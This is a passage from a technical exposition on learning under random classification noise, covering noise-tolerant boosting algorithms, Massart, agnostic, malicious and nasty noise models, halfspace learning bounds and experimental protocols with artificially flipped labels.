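The 2022 paper tested ModaBoost on noisy versions of the four-example data set, with four proper losses and a range of margins γ and noise rates. Below some threshold of γ, the linear classifiers fell to 50% accuracy on the clean labels, and more noise tended to raise that threshold. Trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers classified every example correctly and estimated the noisy label probability correctly. The tree needed one prediction at its root, and the nearest-neighbour classifier needed three rounds, one for each distinct input.

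This test is easy for a tree because all four labels are positive, so a tree with no questions can answer +1 everywhere. The linear vote has no constant term that would let it do the same. Adding a mirror image (−x, −1) of every example would make the test fairer. If the loss treats the two labels alike, the mirror images don't change the average loss of any linear vote, and a constant term no longer helps because its best value is zero by symmetry. A tree now needs only one question, whether the first coordinate is positive. At η = 0.1, the two resulting leaves have 90% and 10% positive labels. The advantage of trees therefore doesn't depend on all the labels being positive.

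A more serious limit is that the paper assumes training on the whole domain, which gives the learner the exact share of positive labels everywhere. With a finite sample, a leaf's majority label can be wrong. If every clean label in a leaf is positive and η = 0.2, the majority is wrong 20% of the time with one example in the leaf, 5.8% with five and 0.4% with fifteen. A tree that keeps splitting until each leaf has one example reproduces every flipped label, as does a one-nearest-neighbour classifier when no input appears twice.

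Trees can also need many more leaves than a linear classifier needs weights. In Long and Servedio's data with 21 yes-or-no features, a majority vote is always right, but there are 194,040 possible penalizers. A single tree would have to split on many features before its leaves were reliable, which would leave few of the 4,000 training examples in each. ModaBoost's guarantees reflect this difference. The number of rounds that suffices grows as 1/(ε²γ²) for linear classifiers, where γ is the weak learner's advantage over guessing, but exponentially in 1/(ε²γ²) for trees.

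### What Long and Servedio had already said

Long and Servedio anticipated the main point when they noted that an unrestricted learner could avoid the failure by making every prediction with the same low confidence. Their theorem covers only boosters that output a linear vote over fixed base classifiers, so ModaBoost's trees do not contradict it. Mansour and his co-authors added a boosting procedure that succeeds with the same losses. They also collected dozens of papers that cite Long and Servedio, and found only one, by Robert Schapire, that alludes to the need for a richer set of classifiers.

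The failure, however, depends on both a convex potential and a restricted linear vote, and changing either can prevent it. The unhinged loss, for example, finds a linear classifier that gets all four examples right at any noise rate below 1/2. The 2022 paper acknowledges the role of the loss in its discussion and warns against blaming the model alone. It suggests that people who need a linear classifier, perhaps because it is easy to interpret, consider changing the loss.

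### Boosting with branching programs

*Boosting in the Presence of Noise* (Kalai and Servedio, 2003) introduced a booster that provably tolerates RCN, five years before the theorem on convex potentials. The booster modifies an algorithm by Yishay Mansour and David McAllester that builds a branching program, which is like a decision tree except that separate branches can lead to the same leaf.

The booster starts with one leaf and repeatedly splits a leaf in two. For each possible split, it runs the weak learner on the examples that reach the leaf, after rebalancing them so that positives and negatives are equally common. Rebalancing matters because a weak learner only has to be right with probability 1/2 + γ. If 80% of the examples were positive and γ = 0.1, a hypothesis that always predicts "positive" would meet that standard without providing any information.

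The booster measures progress by each leaf's uncertainty, 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the leaf's share of positives. This uncertainty is at least twice the leaf's error, and a split multiplies it by at most 1 − 2γ². After each split, the booster merges leaves with similar values of p, as long as the merges undo less than half of the improvement. This merging keeps the program from growing exponentially large, as a tree could.

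AdaBoost can give an example with a flipped label more weight round after round, but a branching program cannot. A newly drawn example's route through the program depends only on the base classifiers' outputs on its input, so within each leaf, labels are still flipped independently at rate η. The label matters only when the booster rebalances the leaf.

That step needs care because the booster has no access to the true labels. Suppose 30% of the inputs in a leaf are truly positive and η = 0.2. The booster discards 80% of the examples labelled negative, which leaves equal numbers of true positives and true negatives. True negatives are now mislabelled more often than true positives, so the booster also relabels about 34% of the examples labelled positive as negative. The weak learner then receives balanced data with RCN at a rate of 0.37, and the method requires it to tolerate that noise.

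As the share of true positives falls towards η, the noise rate in the rebalanced data approaches 1/2. The booster therefore stops splitting a leaf when the rarer clean label's share is below η + τ/2, where τ is a small allowance chosen in advance. Its final clean error is at most η + τ, and the number of splits and merges it needs grows roughly as 1/γ⁴.

### Martingale boosting

*Martingale Boosting* (Long and Servedio, 2008) describes a simpler design with a better dependence on γ. The booster sorts examples into bins by how many positive predictions they have received from base classifiers so far. In each round, it trains a separate base classifier for every bin. An example moves one bin to the right if its bin's classifier predicts positive, and otherwise stays in place. After T rounds, the booster predicts positive for examples with at least T/2 positive predictions.

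Suppose every base classifier is right with probability at least 1/2 + γ on the positives in its bin, and also on the negatives. The count for a random positive example is then a random walk that rises on average by more than half a step per round, and for a negative example by less. Martingale theory gives a final error of at most e^(−γ²T/2) after T rounds. With γ = 0.1, an error of 1% takes 922 rounds and about 425,500 base classifiers, although each example passes through only 922 of them. An ordinary weak learner may do well on only one of the two labels. The booster can correct for this by rebalancing both the data and the base classifier's answers, but this takes about four times as many rounds.

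Martingale boosting suits noisy labels because it bins examples by their number of positive answers rather than correct answers. Whether an answer is correct depends on the label, so if examples were binned by correct answers, a label flip would send an example to a different bin. Freund's older Boost-by-Majority algorithm groups examples by correct answers, and Long and Servedio could not prove that it tolerates noise as well. In martingale boosting, each bin receives data with RCN at the original rate η. The booster then rebalances each bin by Kalai and Servedio's method and reaches a clean error of η + τ in about 8 ln(3/τ)/γ² rounds.

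The original version of martingale boosting cannot take advantage of base classifiers that are better than γ requires. Long and Servedio's *Adaptive Martingale Boosting* removes this drawback, and its extension to base classifiers with graded answers lets the method handle the four-example data set. For noise rates below 1/4, the guaranteed accuracy on that data set is above 3/4, so all four examples are classified correctly. Long and Servedio expect branching-program boosters to work best when data is plentiful, because these boosters divide the training examples among many bins.

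### Why no black-box booster can guarantee accuracy above 1 − η

Kalai and Servedio proved that no efficient booster that treats its weak learner as a black box can guarantee a clean error any fixed amount below η, the rate at which the noisy labels themselves are wrong. Such a booster can run the weak learner on any data it can produce and use the classifiers it returns, but cannot inspect the learner's code. All the boosters known to Kalai and Servedio worked this way.

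The difficulty arises when fewer than a fraction η of the inputs are positive. Suppose 10% are positive and η = 0.2. Correctly labelled positives then make up 8% of all examples, and negatives mislabelled as positive make up 18%. Even if the booster discards every example labelled negative, 69% of the rest are truly negative. The weak learner can therefore satisfy its guarantee for any γ up to 0.19 by always predicting negative, but the booster learns nothing from that prediction.

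The proof uses a target function that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a random one, and that is positive on slightly less than a fraction η of inputs. The weak learner has this function built in, but returns it only if its sample contains many different inputs and nearly half of them are truly positive. Otherwise it predicts "negative", except on inputs that appear many times in the sample, for which it returns the majority label. Without that exception, a booster could obtain balanced data by repeating one positive and one negative input. The booster can neither work out the function alone nor assemble a sample that would make the weak learner return it. The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because a booster with exponential time could try every guess about which labels had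 flipped.

This limit comes from how little a weak learner has to guarantee. Kalai and Servedio therefore define a slightly stronger "okay learner", which must beat guessing when the error rates on positives and negatives are weighted equally, even if one label is rare. A constant answer has a weighted error of exactly 1/2, so it no longer qualifies. With an okay learner that tolerates noise, their booster can reach any clean error above zero. The limit also does not rule out algorithms designed for a particular class, such as the efficient halfspace learners described earlier.

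### Boosters that give up on some examples

A booster can also keep the linear vote but use a non-convex potential. Freund developed a series of such algorithms. Boost-by-Majority (1995) fixes the number of rounds in advance. In later rounds, it gives little weight to examples so far on the wrong side that they are unlikely to end up classified correctly. BrownBoost (2001) removes the fixed number of rounds and gives better base classifiers larger weights. RobustBoost (2009) also aims for a minimum margin θ on the examples it does not give up on.

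RobustBoost has a clock t that runs from 0 to 1, and its potential changes as the clock advances. An example's weight follows a bell curve,

exp(−(m − μ(t))²/(2σ(t)²)),

where m is its current margin. The curve narrows over time, with σ falling from about 2.5 to 0.1 at Freund's settings. An example whose margin is 5 below the centre μ(t) has about 14% of the maximum weight at the start and less than 0.1% halfway through. LogitBoost's weights, by contrast, keep rising towards their maximum as the margin becomes more negative.

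In each round, RobustBoost chooses both the new base classifier's weight and how far to advance the clock so that the average potential stays constant. The average potential starts at ε, an error goal set by the user. By t = 1, it is close to the fraction of examples with margins below the target θ, so the algorithm finishes with that fraction at about ε. If ε is too low to achieve, the clock stops before it reaches 1.

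Freund tested RobustBoost with ε = 0.14 on the 21-feature data with 10% noise. Its clean training error was 5.5% with θ = 0 and 0.9% with θ = 0.2, compared with more than 22% for AdaBoost and LogitBoost. After 100 rounds, RobustBoost gave almost no weight to the large-margin examples, flipped or not, so the flipped ones no longer pushed the vote away from the right answer.

The gap was smaller on a second artificial problem, in which 20 features are uniform between 0 and 1 and the label is positive if the first five add up to at least 2.5. With 2,000 training examples and base classifiers that compare one feature with a threshold, the clean test errors were:

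| Noise rate | AdaBoost | LogitBoost | RobustBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.5% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| 0.2 | 15.6% | 11.2% | 6.5% |

Freund set ε to 0.15 and 0.25 in these tests, a little above the noise rates. Cheamanunkul and colleagues showed in 2014 that the results depend heavily on this choice. On the 21-feature data at η = 0.1, BrownBoost and RobustBoost both had a clean training error of 40% when ε was 0.08. With ε = 0.12, the error fell to 14% for BrownBoost and zero for RobustBoost. The researchers therefore proposed starting with ε = 0 and raising it slightly whenever the clock gets stuck, which avoids having to know the noise rate. The errors on new examples with clean labels were as follows for this method and for LogitBoost on the same data.

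| Margin | Noise rate | LogitBoost | BrownBoost | RobustBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/21 | 0.1 | 22% | 0% | 1% |
| 1/21 | 0.2 | 23% | 3% | 5% |
| 1/21 | 0.3 | 24% | 9% | 12% |
| 5/21 | 0.1 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 5/21 | 0.2 | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| 5/21 | 0.3 | 11% | 4% | 3% |

The advantage was much smaller on natural data. Cheamanunkul and colleagues used Satimage, a standard satellite image dataset, and measured how often a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. With 4,504 training examples and no added noise, AdaBoost reached 98.3%, compared with 97.7% for BrownBoost and 97.6% for RobustBoost. At 20% noise, AdaBoost fell behind, with 96.8% against 97.5% for BrownBoost and 97.2% for RobustBoost. The gap widened when the noisy training set had only 1,126 examples. AdaBoost then scored 94.6%, while BrownBoost reached 96.1% and RobustBoost 96.6%.

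These results are experimental, and neither paper proves that BrownBoost or RobustBoost tolerates RCN in general. Long and Servedio's theorem covers only convex potentials, so it does not rule this out. *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (2025) minimises the worst-case probability of error directly, without choosing a potential.

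## Why is random classification noise the standard model, and how does it compare with other label noise?

### Reasons for using a single flip rate

RCN flips every label with the same probability, but real labelling errors are rarely so uniform. Angluin and Laird chose it because it fits data that a reliable mechanism selects and an unreliable one labels. Diochnos adds that RCN is a natural benchmark, and that researchers have therefore used it widely to study which classes are learnable. However, *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) calls RCN "a much milder noise assumption" than the one it studies, and *Classification Under Misspecification* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2020) counts it among "overly simplistic models of noise".

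RCN's mathematics may also help explain its popularity, though this is an inference rather than a reason its users give. RCN has one parameter, and because the flips don't depend on the input, that parameter enters exact formulas such as the error identity. Another such formula, used by Lee and Barber (2021) in *Binary classification with corrupted labels*, treats the noisy labels as a mixture of clean and coin-toss labels. The coin-toss part penalises very confident scores, as regularisation does, so when a linear classifier separates the classes perfectly, a few flips can lower the trained classifier's clean loss. Lee and Barber's upper bound on that loss is lowest when η is about √(d ln n / n), up to constants, for d features and n examples, which is roughly 0.1 for 10 features and 10,000 examples.

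RCN also leaves the best classifier identifiable at any noise rate below 1/2, so if a learner fails with unlimited data, the cause is its algorithm. Under some of the models below, no algorithm can succeed, even with unlimited data.

Finally, RCN is easy to simulate. *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* (Frénay and Kabán, 2014) reports that few real data sets mark which examples are mislabelled, so most experimenters add the errors themselves.

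### Seven kinds of noise in one clinic

Lee and Barber illustrate label noise with medical tests. Suppose a clinic wants to use patients' measurements to predict who has a disease. Some true rule gives the correct answer for every patient, but the training labels come from an imperfect test. The table shows what could go wrong under each noise model.

| Model | What happens at the clinic | Limit on the noise |
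|---|---|---|
| RCN | Every result is wrong with probability 0.2. | One rate, below 1/2 |
| Class-dependent noise | The test misses 30% of ill patients and gives 10% of healthy ones a false alarm. | The two rates add up to less than 1 |
| Massart noise | The test is wrong for 20% of early-stage patients and 5% of everyone else. | No patient's rate exceeds η, which is below 1/2 |
| Malicious classification noise | Each result has a 20% chance of reaching a saboteur, who may reverse it. | Random opportunities at rate η, below 1/2 |
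| Agnostic (adversarial) label noise | A saboteur reverses the result of every patient over 80. | At most a fraction η of all patients |
| Malicious noise | Each record has a 20% chance of reaching a saboteur, who may replace the measurements as well as the result. | Random opportunities at rate η |
| Nasty noise | A saboteur reads the whole data set, then chooses 20% of the records and replaces them. | About a fraction η of the sample |

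RCN is a special case of every other model here, apart from small fluctuations in the number of errors under nasty noise, because an adversary can always choose to flip each label independently with probability η. An algorithm that fails under RCN at rate η therefore can't have a general guarantee under any of the other models at that rate. This is why negative results such as Long and Servedio's theorem on boosting matter so much. A positive result under RCN, however, may not hold under the other models.

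The table is ordered only roughly by strength. The agnostic saboteur chooses whom to target but can't change the measurements, while the malicious one can change everything, but only when it gets an opportunity. Massart noise and malicious classification noise are nearly the same, except that under malicious classification noise the saboteur may also react to earlier examples. If that saboteur uses its opportunities to reverse every early-stage result and a quarter of the others, the flip rates are 20% and 5%, as in the Massart row.

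Some models fall between these, such as Tsybakov noise, which allows flip rates arbitrarily close to 1/2 on rare inputs. The share of inputs with a flip rate within t of 1/2 must be at most A·t^(α/(1−α)), for constants A > 0 and α between 0 and 1.

Applied researchers often use a three-way classification instead. In Frénay and Kabán's version, noise completely at random, such as RCN, depends on neither the true class nor the features. Noise at random, such as class-dependent noise, depends only on the true class. Noise not at random, such as Massart noise, also depends on the features, as when annotators mislabel hard-to-read scans more often. Diochnos uses the same names but puts Massart noise under "at random", because chance still decides each flip, and reserves "not at random" for adversaries.

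### What survives when the flip rate varies

Suppose the label of input x flips with probability η(x). Each mistake that a classifier makes on x then adds 1 − 2η(x) to its noisy error, in proportion to how common x is, instead of the constant 1 − 2η. The error identity becomes

noisy error = average of η(x) + average of (1 − 2η(x)) · [1 if the classifier is wrong on x, otherwise 0].

When the flip rate varies between patients, label noise can change the ranking of classifiers. If one classifier is wrong on 10% of patients, all with a flip rate of 0.4, its mistakes add 0.1 × (1 − 2 × 0.4) = 0.02 to its noisy error. If another is wrong on 5% of patients, none of whose results ever flip, its mistakes add 0.05. The first classifier has the lower noisy error but twice the clean error.

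The true rule still has the lowest error on noisy labels, because its error is the average of η(x) and other classifiers can only add to that. If no flip rate exceeds η, a classifier with clean error ε has a noisy error at least ε(1 − 2η) higher than the true rule's. Angluin and Laird's proof relies on this same gap, so ERM works under Massart noise with the same sample size, provided that the class contains the true rule. If it doesn't, ERM may choose the worse of the two classifiers above, however much data it has.

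Robert Sloan proved that ERM also withstands malicious classification noise. Diochnos's version of the proof starts with an RCN sample, in which every opportunity led to a flip, and then lets the adversary undo some of the flips. Each correction reduces the true rule's disagreements with the sample by one and changes a bad classifier's disagreements by one, up or down, so the true rule's advantage either stays the same or grows by two. Diochnos remarks that the name "malicious" is slightly paradoxical, since this adversary generally leaves fewer wrong labels than RCN does.

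These results help only when ERM is computationally feasible. The general method for efficient learning, Kearns's correction of statistical queries (SQ), needs a uniform flip rate. When the rate varies, having an SQ algorithm no longer guarantees noise tolerance, as Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019) point out in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*.

### How less noise can break a halfspace learner

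Massart noise is harder to handle than RCN, even though a Massart bound of η allows at most as many wrong labels, on average, as RCN at rate η. Chen and colleagues explain that algorithms designed for RCN are nearly always too closely tuned to one fixed noise rate.

The simple halfspace algorithm from an earlier section shows how this happens. It reduces a loss that charges (1 − η)|w·x| when w disagrees with a label and gives back η|w·x| when it agrees. If w disagrees with a fraction e of the noisy labels on x, the average loss there is

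(e − η)|w·x|.

Under RCN, a correct answer has e = η and zero loss. But if some input's labels never flip, a correct answer there has e = 0 and a loss of −η|w·x|. The learner can then lower its total loss by increasing |w·x| for that input, even if this raises the loss on other inputs.

Take η = 0.2 and two equally common inputs, (0.1, −0.2) and (0.1, 0.9), both with the true label +1. The weights (1, 0) classify both correctly.

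| Weights | Score on (0.1, −0.2) | Score on (0.1, 0.9) | Loss if both inputs have 20% noise | Loss if only (0.1, −0.2) does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.01 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | −0.04 | 0.62 | 0.012 | −0.05 |

With uniform noise, the correct weights have the lowest loss of any weight vector of length 1. After we remove all the noise from the second input, the weight vector (0.8, 0.6) has the lowest loss instead, and it misclassifies half the data. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos prove more generally that, under Massart noise, minimising any convex loss over the whole data set can't guarantee a halfspace even slightly better than guessing, even if there is a margin.

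### Learning halfspaces under Massart noise

In 1988 Sloan asked whether an efficient algorithm could learn disjunctions, rules that join features with "or", under Massart noise. For three decades, nobody knew how to efficiently guarantee even 49% error when each label was flipped with probability at most 1%.

Diakonikolas and colleagues solved the problem in 2019 for all halfspaces and any distribution of inputs. Their algorithm minimises nearly the same loss as above, but uses the resulting w only where |w·x| is large. If the loss's parameter is set slightly above η, the true weights have a negative average loss, so the minimiser w does too. Since the loss on each input is its excess error multiplied by |w·x|, w must disagree with at most about a fraction η of the labels where |w·x| exceeds some threshold T. The algorithm keeps w's answers there and repeats the process on the remaining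 inputs. In the example, a threshold of 0.3 keeps the correct answer for (0.1, 0.9) and leaves only (0.1, −0.2) for the second round.

The result is a list of halfspaces with a noisy error of at most η + ε. A year later, Chen and colleagues showed how to reach the same error with a single halfspace. *Boosting in the Presence of Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) gave the first efficient booster for this model, also with an error arbitrarily close to η.

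Chandrasekaran and colleagues then reduced the amount of data needed to learn halfspaces with margin γ. Their algorithm, the Perspectron, divides each example's pull on w by |w·x| + γ, so inputs far from the boundary count for less. At the bad weights (0.8, 0.6), the clean input pulls the second weight up by 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the misclassified input pulls it down by 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. With γ = 0.1, the division changes the upward pull to 0.18/0.72 = 0.25 and the downward pull to 0.12/0.14 = 0.86. The downward pull is now larger, so w turns back towards the correct answer.

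The Perspectron needs about 1/(γ²ε²) examples, up to logarithmic factors. This matches the best bound for efficient algorithms under RCN, whereas Chen and colleagues' method needed 1/(γ⁴ε³). For γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the number of examples falls from about 10 billion to about a million, ignoring constants. With unlimited computing time, learning under Massart noise takes essentially as many examples as learning from clean labels, as long as η isn't close to 1/2. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) puts that number at about 1/(γ²ε).

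So margin halfspaces are no harder to learn under Massart noise than under RCN if the goal is a noisy error of η + ε. But this goal is much weaker under Massart noise. Reaching it under RCN means a clean error of only ε/(1 − 2η), whereas under Massart noise the true rule's noisy error is the average flip rate, which may be far below η. For example, if the test is wrong for 20% of early-stage patients and never for anyone else, and 5% of patients are at an early stage, the true rule has a noisy error of 1%, but the algorithms guarantee only about 20%.

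Efficient algorithms probably can't do much better. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues proved in *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2022) that no polynomial-time learner can guarantee an error below some constant times η, even if the best halfspace is almost perfect. The proof assumes that learning with errors (LWE) takes close to exponential time, and converts LWE's noisy equations into labelled examples. If the equations contain a secret solution, the labels follow a halfspace with Massart noise, and if the equations are random, the labels are nearly independent of the inputs. A learner with low error could tell the two cases apart and so break LWE. The theorem relies on unstructured LWE, whereas the quantum attack described earlier affects structured versions. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) had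 already proved a similar limit for SQ algorithms without a hardness assumption.

These limits apply when the inputs can have any distribution. According to *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020), polynomial-time algorithms that come within ε of the best halfspace have existed since 2015 for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere. In *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026), the learner must also check that the data justify its assumptions about the inputs.

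### When an adversary chooses where the errors fall

Agnostic noise can make an input's labels uninformative, whereas Massart noise can't, because every flip rate stays below 1/2. Suppose two candidate rules disagree only on one type of patient, who makes up a fraction 2η of the population. An adversary who reverses half of these patients' results alters only a fraction η of all results, but the labels for this type are then equally likely to be positive or negative whichever rule is true. A classifier that gives this type one fixed answer has a clean error of 2η under one of the two rules.

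Learning under agnostic noise is also much harder computationally. When inputs can have any distribution, there is strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing, even if some halfspace fits almost all the labels. Well-behaved inputs help only partly. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) studies halfspaces through the origin with d independent Gaussian features. Under RCN, efficient algorithms can get arbitrarily close to the best such halfspace. Under agnostic noise, if LWE is hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error within 1/(log d)^(1/2+c) of the best, for any c > 0. For c near zero, this gap only halves, from about 0.38 to 0.19, as d grows from a thousand to a trillion. Efficient algorithms can still guarantee an error within a constant factor of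 the best, which is useful when the best error is small.

### Why learners can't withstand much malicious noise

Changing inputs as well as labels gives a saboteur a different kind of power. Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved that no learner can guarantee a clean error below ε if malicious noise occurs at a rate of ε/(1 + ε) or more. Their original version gave the learner separate sources of positive and negative examples. Diochnos adapts the argument to a single source, with just two inputs:

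1. Let u have probability 1 − ε and v have probability ε. Choose two rules that agree on u and disagree on v. For instance, one conjunction requires the first n − 1 features and the other requires all n. Then u has every feature, and v lacks only the last.
2. At each opportunity, the saboteur replaces the example with v and gives it the wrong label.
3. The learner now sees v with the right label with probability (1 − η)ε, and with the wrong label with probability η.
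4. These are equal when η = ε/(1 + ε). The data then have exactly the same distribution whichever rule is true, so no sample, however large, can distinguish the rules.
5. Whatever fixed answer the learner gives on v is wrong under one of the rules, and so its error there is at least ε.

For ε = 0.05, a noise rate of about 4.8% is enough. The learner sees v with each label 4.8% of the time and u the other 90.5%. A saboteur with more opportunities than necessary can leave the surplus examples unchanged.

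Under RCN at the far higher rate of 20%, v would appear with the right label in 4% of examples and the wrong label in 1%, so the majority label for v would still be correct. An adversary who can change only labels can corrupt only a fraction η of v's own appearances. A malicious adversary can also turn examples of u into wrongly labeled copies of v, which is very effective when v is rare.

### The lowest possible error under adversarial noise

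Solving η = ε/(1 + ε) for ε gives an error of η/(1 − η), which ERM can approach. The proof assumes that the classifier always gives the same answer on the same input. If it instead picks v's label by a coin toss, its error is ε/2 under both rules. Researchers had known since the 1990s that no learner could beat ε/2, but not whether one could reach it with a reasonable amount of data. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proved that one can, and also found the best possible errors for the other adversarial models. The percentages are for η = 0.05.

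| Noise | Lowest clean error with fixed answers | Lowest clean error with randomised answers |
|---|---|---|
| RCN, Massart or malicious classification noise | 0 | 0 |
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η) = 5.3% | half of that, 2.6% |
| Agnostic label noise | 2η = 10% | η = 5% |
| Nasty noise | 2η = 10% | 1.5η = 7.5% |

The zeros follow from the results on ERM above and hold only if the class contains the true rule. All the figures are limits that a learner approaches as the sample grows. Under nasty noise, a learner that knows the distribution of the inputs can reduce its error further, to η. Blanc's learner for malicious noise uses a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension and makes only about 1/ε calls to an ERM subroutine. But ERM is intractable for many classes, including halfspaces, so the learner isn't efficient in general.

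Randomisation helps only if some inputs come up repeatedly, as v does. Blanc shows that when no single input has substantial probability, a learner can make all its random choices in advance and output a deterministic classifier with nearly the same error.

Nasty noise is at least as hard as malicious noise, because the saboteur also chooses which records to replace. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc et al., 2025) shows how to convert any learner that works for every input distribution. If the original learner has error τ under malicious noise, the converted one has error of about τ(1 − η) + η under nasty noise. With τ = 2.6% and η = 5%, this gives the 7.5% in the table. That is the lowest possible error, so no general conversion can add less.

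### The objection that people don't err at random

Human annotators make more mistakes on some inputs than on others. Diochnos gives the example of inputs near a decision boundary, which may look very similar but belong to different classes. For this reason, *Learning General Halfspaces with General Massart Noise under the Gaussian Distribution* (2021) calls the Massart model more realistic and describes learners that tolerate only RCN as more brittle. Chen and colleagues add the case of crowdsourcing, where an agency assigns examples at random to workers, some of whom are prejudiced. The prejudiced workers control a random share of the labels but cannot choose which examples they get, as in Massart noise.

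Non-uniform noise can also cause harm that is not visible in an overall error rate. Chen and colleagues varied the flip rates between demographic groups in a standard census data set. Adding noise outside one group sometimes made off-the-shelf algorithms much less accurate on that group, even though its own labels were no noisier than before.

The usual defense of RCN is that it is a first test, because an algorithm that can't handle the mildest noise model can't be expected to handle harsher ones. This argument is sound for worst-case guarantees, since RCN is a special case of the harsher models. It is weaker as a prediction about a particular data set, where the errors may follow a pattern that is easier for the algorithm than uniform flips.

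LogitBoost fails on Long and Servedio's four examples, with γ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, because of flipped copies of (1, 0), the input furthest from the boundary. If only the three examples near the boundary have noisy labels, as might happen with a careful human annotator, LogitBoost's minimiser classifies all four correctly. Weights of about (220, 0) give each of those three its ideal score of 2.2, and the huge score on (1, 0) adds almost no loss because its label never flips. A booster that fails under RCN can therefore succeed when people make mistakes only on borderline cases. The halfspace learner above, by contrast, tolerates RCN but fails when some of the noise is removed.

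Which pattern is closer to real data is an empirical question. Frénay and Kabán wrote in 2014 that it was not yet clear when each of their three types of label noise was the most realistic. They also noted that only a few experimenters had put artificial errors in ambiguous regions instead of spreading them evenly.

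## What do experiments with artificially flipped labels show?

### The protocol

Most experiments on RCN follow the same plan. The experimenter takes a data set with trusted labels, sets some examples aside for testing, and then:

1. flips each training label independently with probability η;
2. trains the learner on the result;
3. measures its error on test examples that still have their original labels;
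4. repeats this with new random flips and several values of η, usually between 0 and 0.4.

The run at η = 0 shows how well the method performs without noise, which matters because even a poor classifier can have a flat error curve. A run at η = 1/2 is a useful control, though few experimenters include one. The labels are then completely random, so any improvement must come from something else.

Several smaller choices can change the result, including whether to flip the validation labels. Experimenters usually pick settings such as the learning rate by comparing accuracy on a validation set held back from training. Someone with only noisy data would have only noisy validation labels, but the simulation in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps 20% of its comparisons for validation with clean labels.

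Validating on noisy labels ranks models correctly on average, because RCN preserves the ranking by error, but a wrong ranking becomes more likely. Suppose two models have clean accuracies of 95% and 93% and disagree on 5% of inputs. With 5,000 clean validation examples, the better model almost always scores higher. With noisy labels at η = 0.4, the expected gap shrinks from 2 points to 0.4, and the worse model scores higher about one time in ten.

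The experimenter must also decide whether to flip the labels once, before training, or again on every pass through the data. Only flipping them once gives a sample from D̄_η. If the labels are flipped anew on each pass with η = 0.2, the learner sees nine independent versions of each label in nine passes, and the majority is wrong only 2% of the time.

Some methods, such as corrected losses, need a value for η. Running them with the true η measures their best possible performance. A fair comparison with methods that don't use η also needs a run in which the learner estimates it.

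### Reading a noisy test set

If the test labels are noisy too, the error identity converts a score into clean error:

clean error = (noisy error − η) / (1 − 2η).

At η = 0.2, a perfect classifier scores 80% on average. A score of 77% means a noisy error of 0.23 and a clean error of 0.03/0.6 = 0.05, so the clean accuracy is 95%.

The division magnifies uncertainty in the measured accuracy. With 1,000 test examples, the 77% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, which becomes 2.2 points for the clean accuracy. An error in η also changes the estimate. Using 0.19 in the formula gives a clean accuracy of 93.5%, and using 0.21 gives 96.6%.

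No classifier can beat 80% on this test set except by luck. If a classifier scores 85% on a large sample, η is lower than the experimenter thinks, the flips depend on the inputs, or some test examples also appear in the training data with the same flipped labels.

Errors in the original labels raise the total noise rate above η. If 5% of them are wrong at random and the experimenter flips 20%, the formula for two rounds of noise gives a total rate of 23%. Wrong test labels, which can be common, also lower the score of a perfect classifier. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) tested models on a set of 498 database questions only after reviewers had corrected 161 of the reference answers.

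### Memorising the flipped labels

The one-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new input the label of the most similar training example, shows how much harm memorisation can do. Gao, Yang and Zhou (2016), in *On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor To Random Noisy Labels*, study this classifier when similar inputs tend to have similar labels. If each input has only one possible clean label, the classifier's clean error under RCN approaches η as the sample grows. At η = 0.2 it therefore matches 100% of the noisy training labels and, with a large enough sample, about 80% of clean test labels and 68% of noisy test labels.

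A majority vote among the k nearest examples avoids this. Gao and colleagues prove that its error approaches the lowest possible error if k grows with the sample size, but more slowly. In their bound, the flips add at most 2η/((1 − 2η)√k) to the error. For k = 100, this is about 7 percentage points at η = 0.2 and 40 at η = 0.4.

Two results from 2017 showed that neural networks can memorise labels, like the first classifier, and average over them, like the second. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 photographs with random ones. Standard networks still fitted the training labels perfectly, but their accuracy on new images was no better than chance.

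In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, David Rolnick and colleagues diluted each correctly labelled handwritten digit with 100 randomly labelled examples. Their network still classified more than 90% of test digits correctly. With ten classes, the right label made up about 10.9% of the labels and each wrong one 9.9%, so the network had to learn from a lead of about one percentage point. They also found that heavier dilution requires a larger training set.

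The usual explanation for both results is that networks tend to learn patterns shared by many examples first and memorise individual wrong labels later. Stopping training early can therefore keep the patterns without the errors. Without such precautions, flipped labels can badly degrade the trained network, as they did with standard training in the CIFAR-10 comparison of loss functions described earlier.

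### Human errors on the same images

Uniform flips are a convenient substitute for human mistakes, and the CIFAR-10N data set allows a direct comparison of the two. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2022), Jiaheng Wei and colleagues had three online workers label each CIFAR-10 training image, then made several sets of labels from the answers. A single worker's labels are wrong about 17–18% of the time, and the majority vote of three is wrong 9% of the time. Using a wrong label whenever any of the three workers gave one raises the error rate to 40%.

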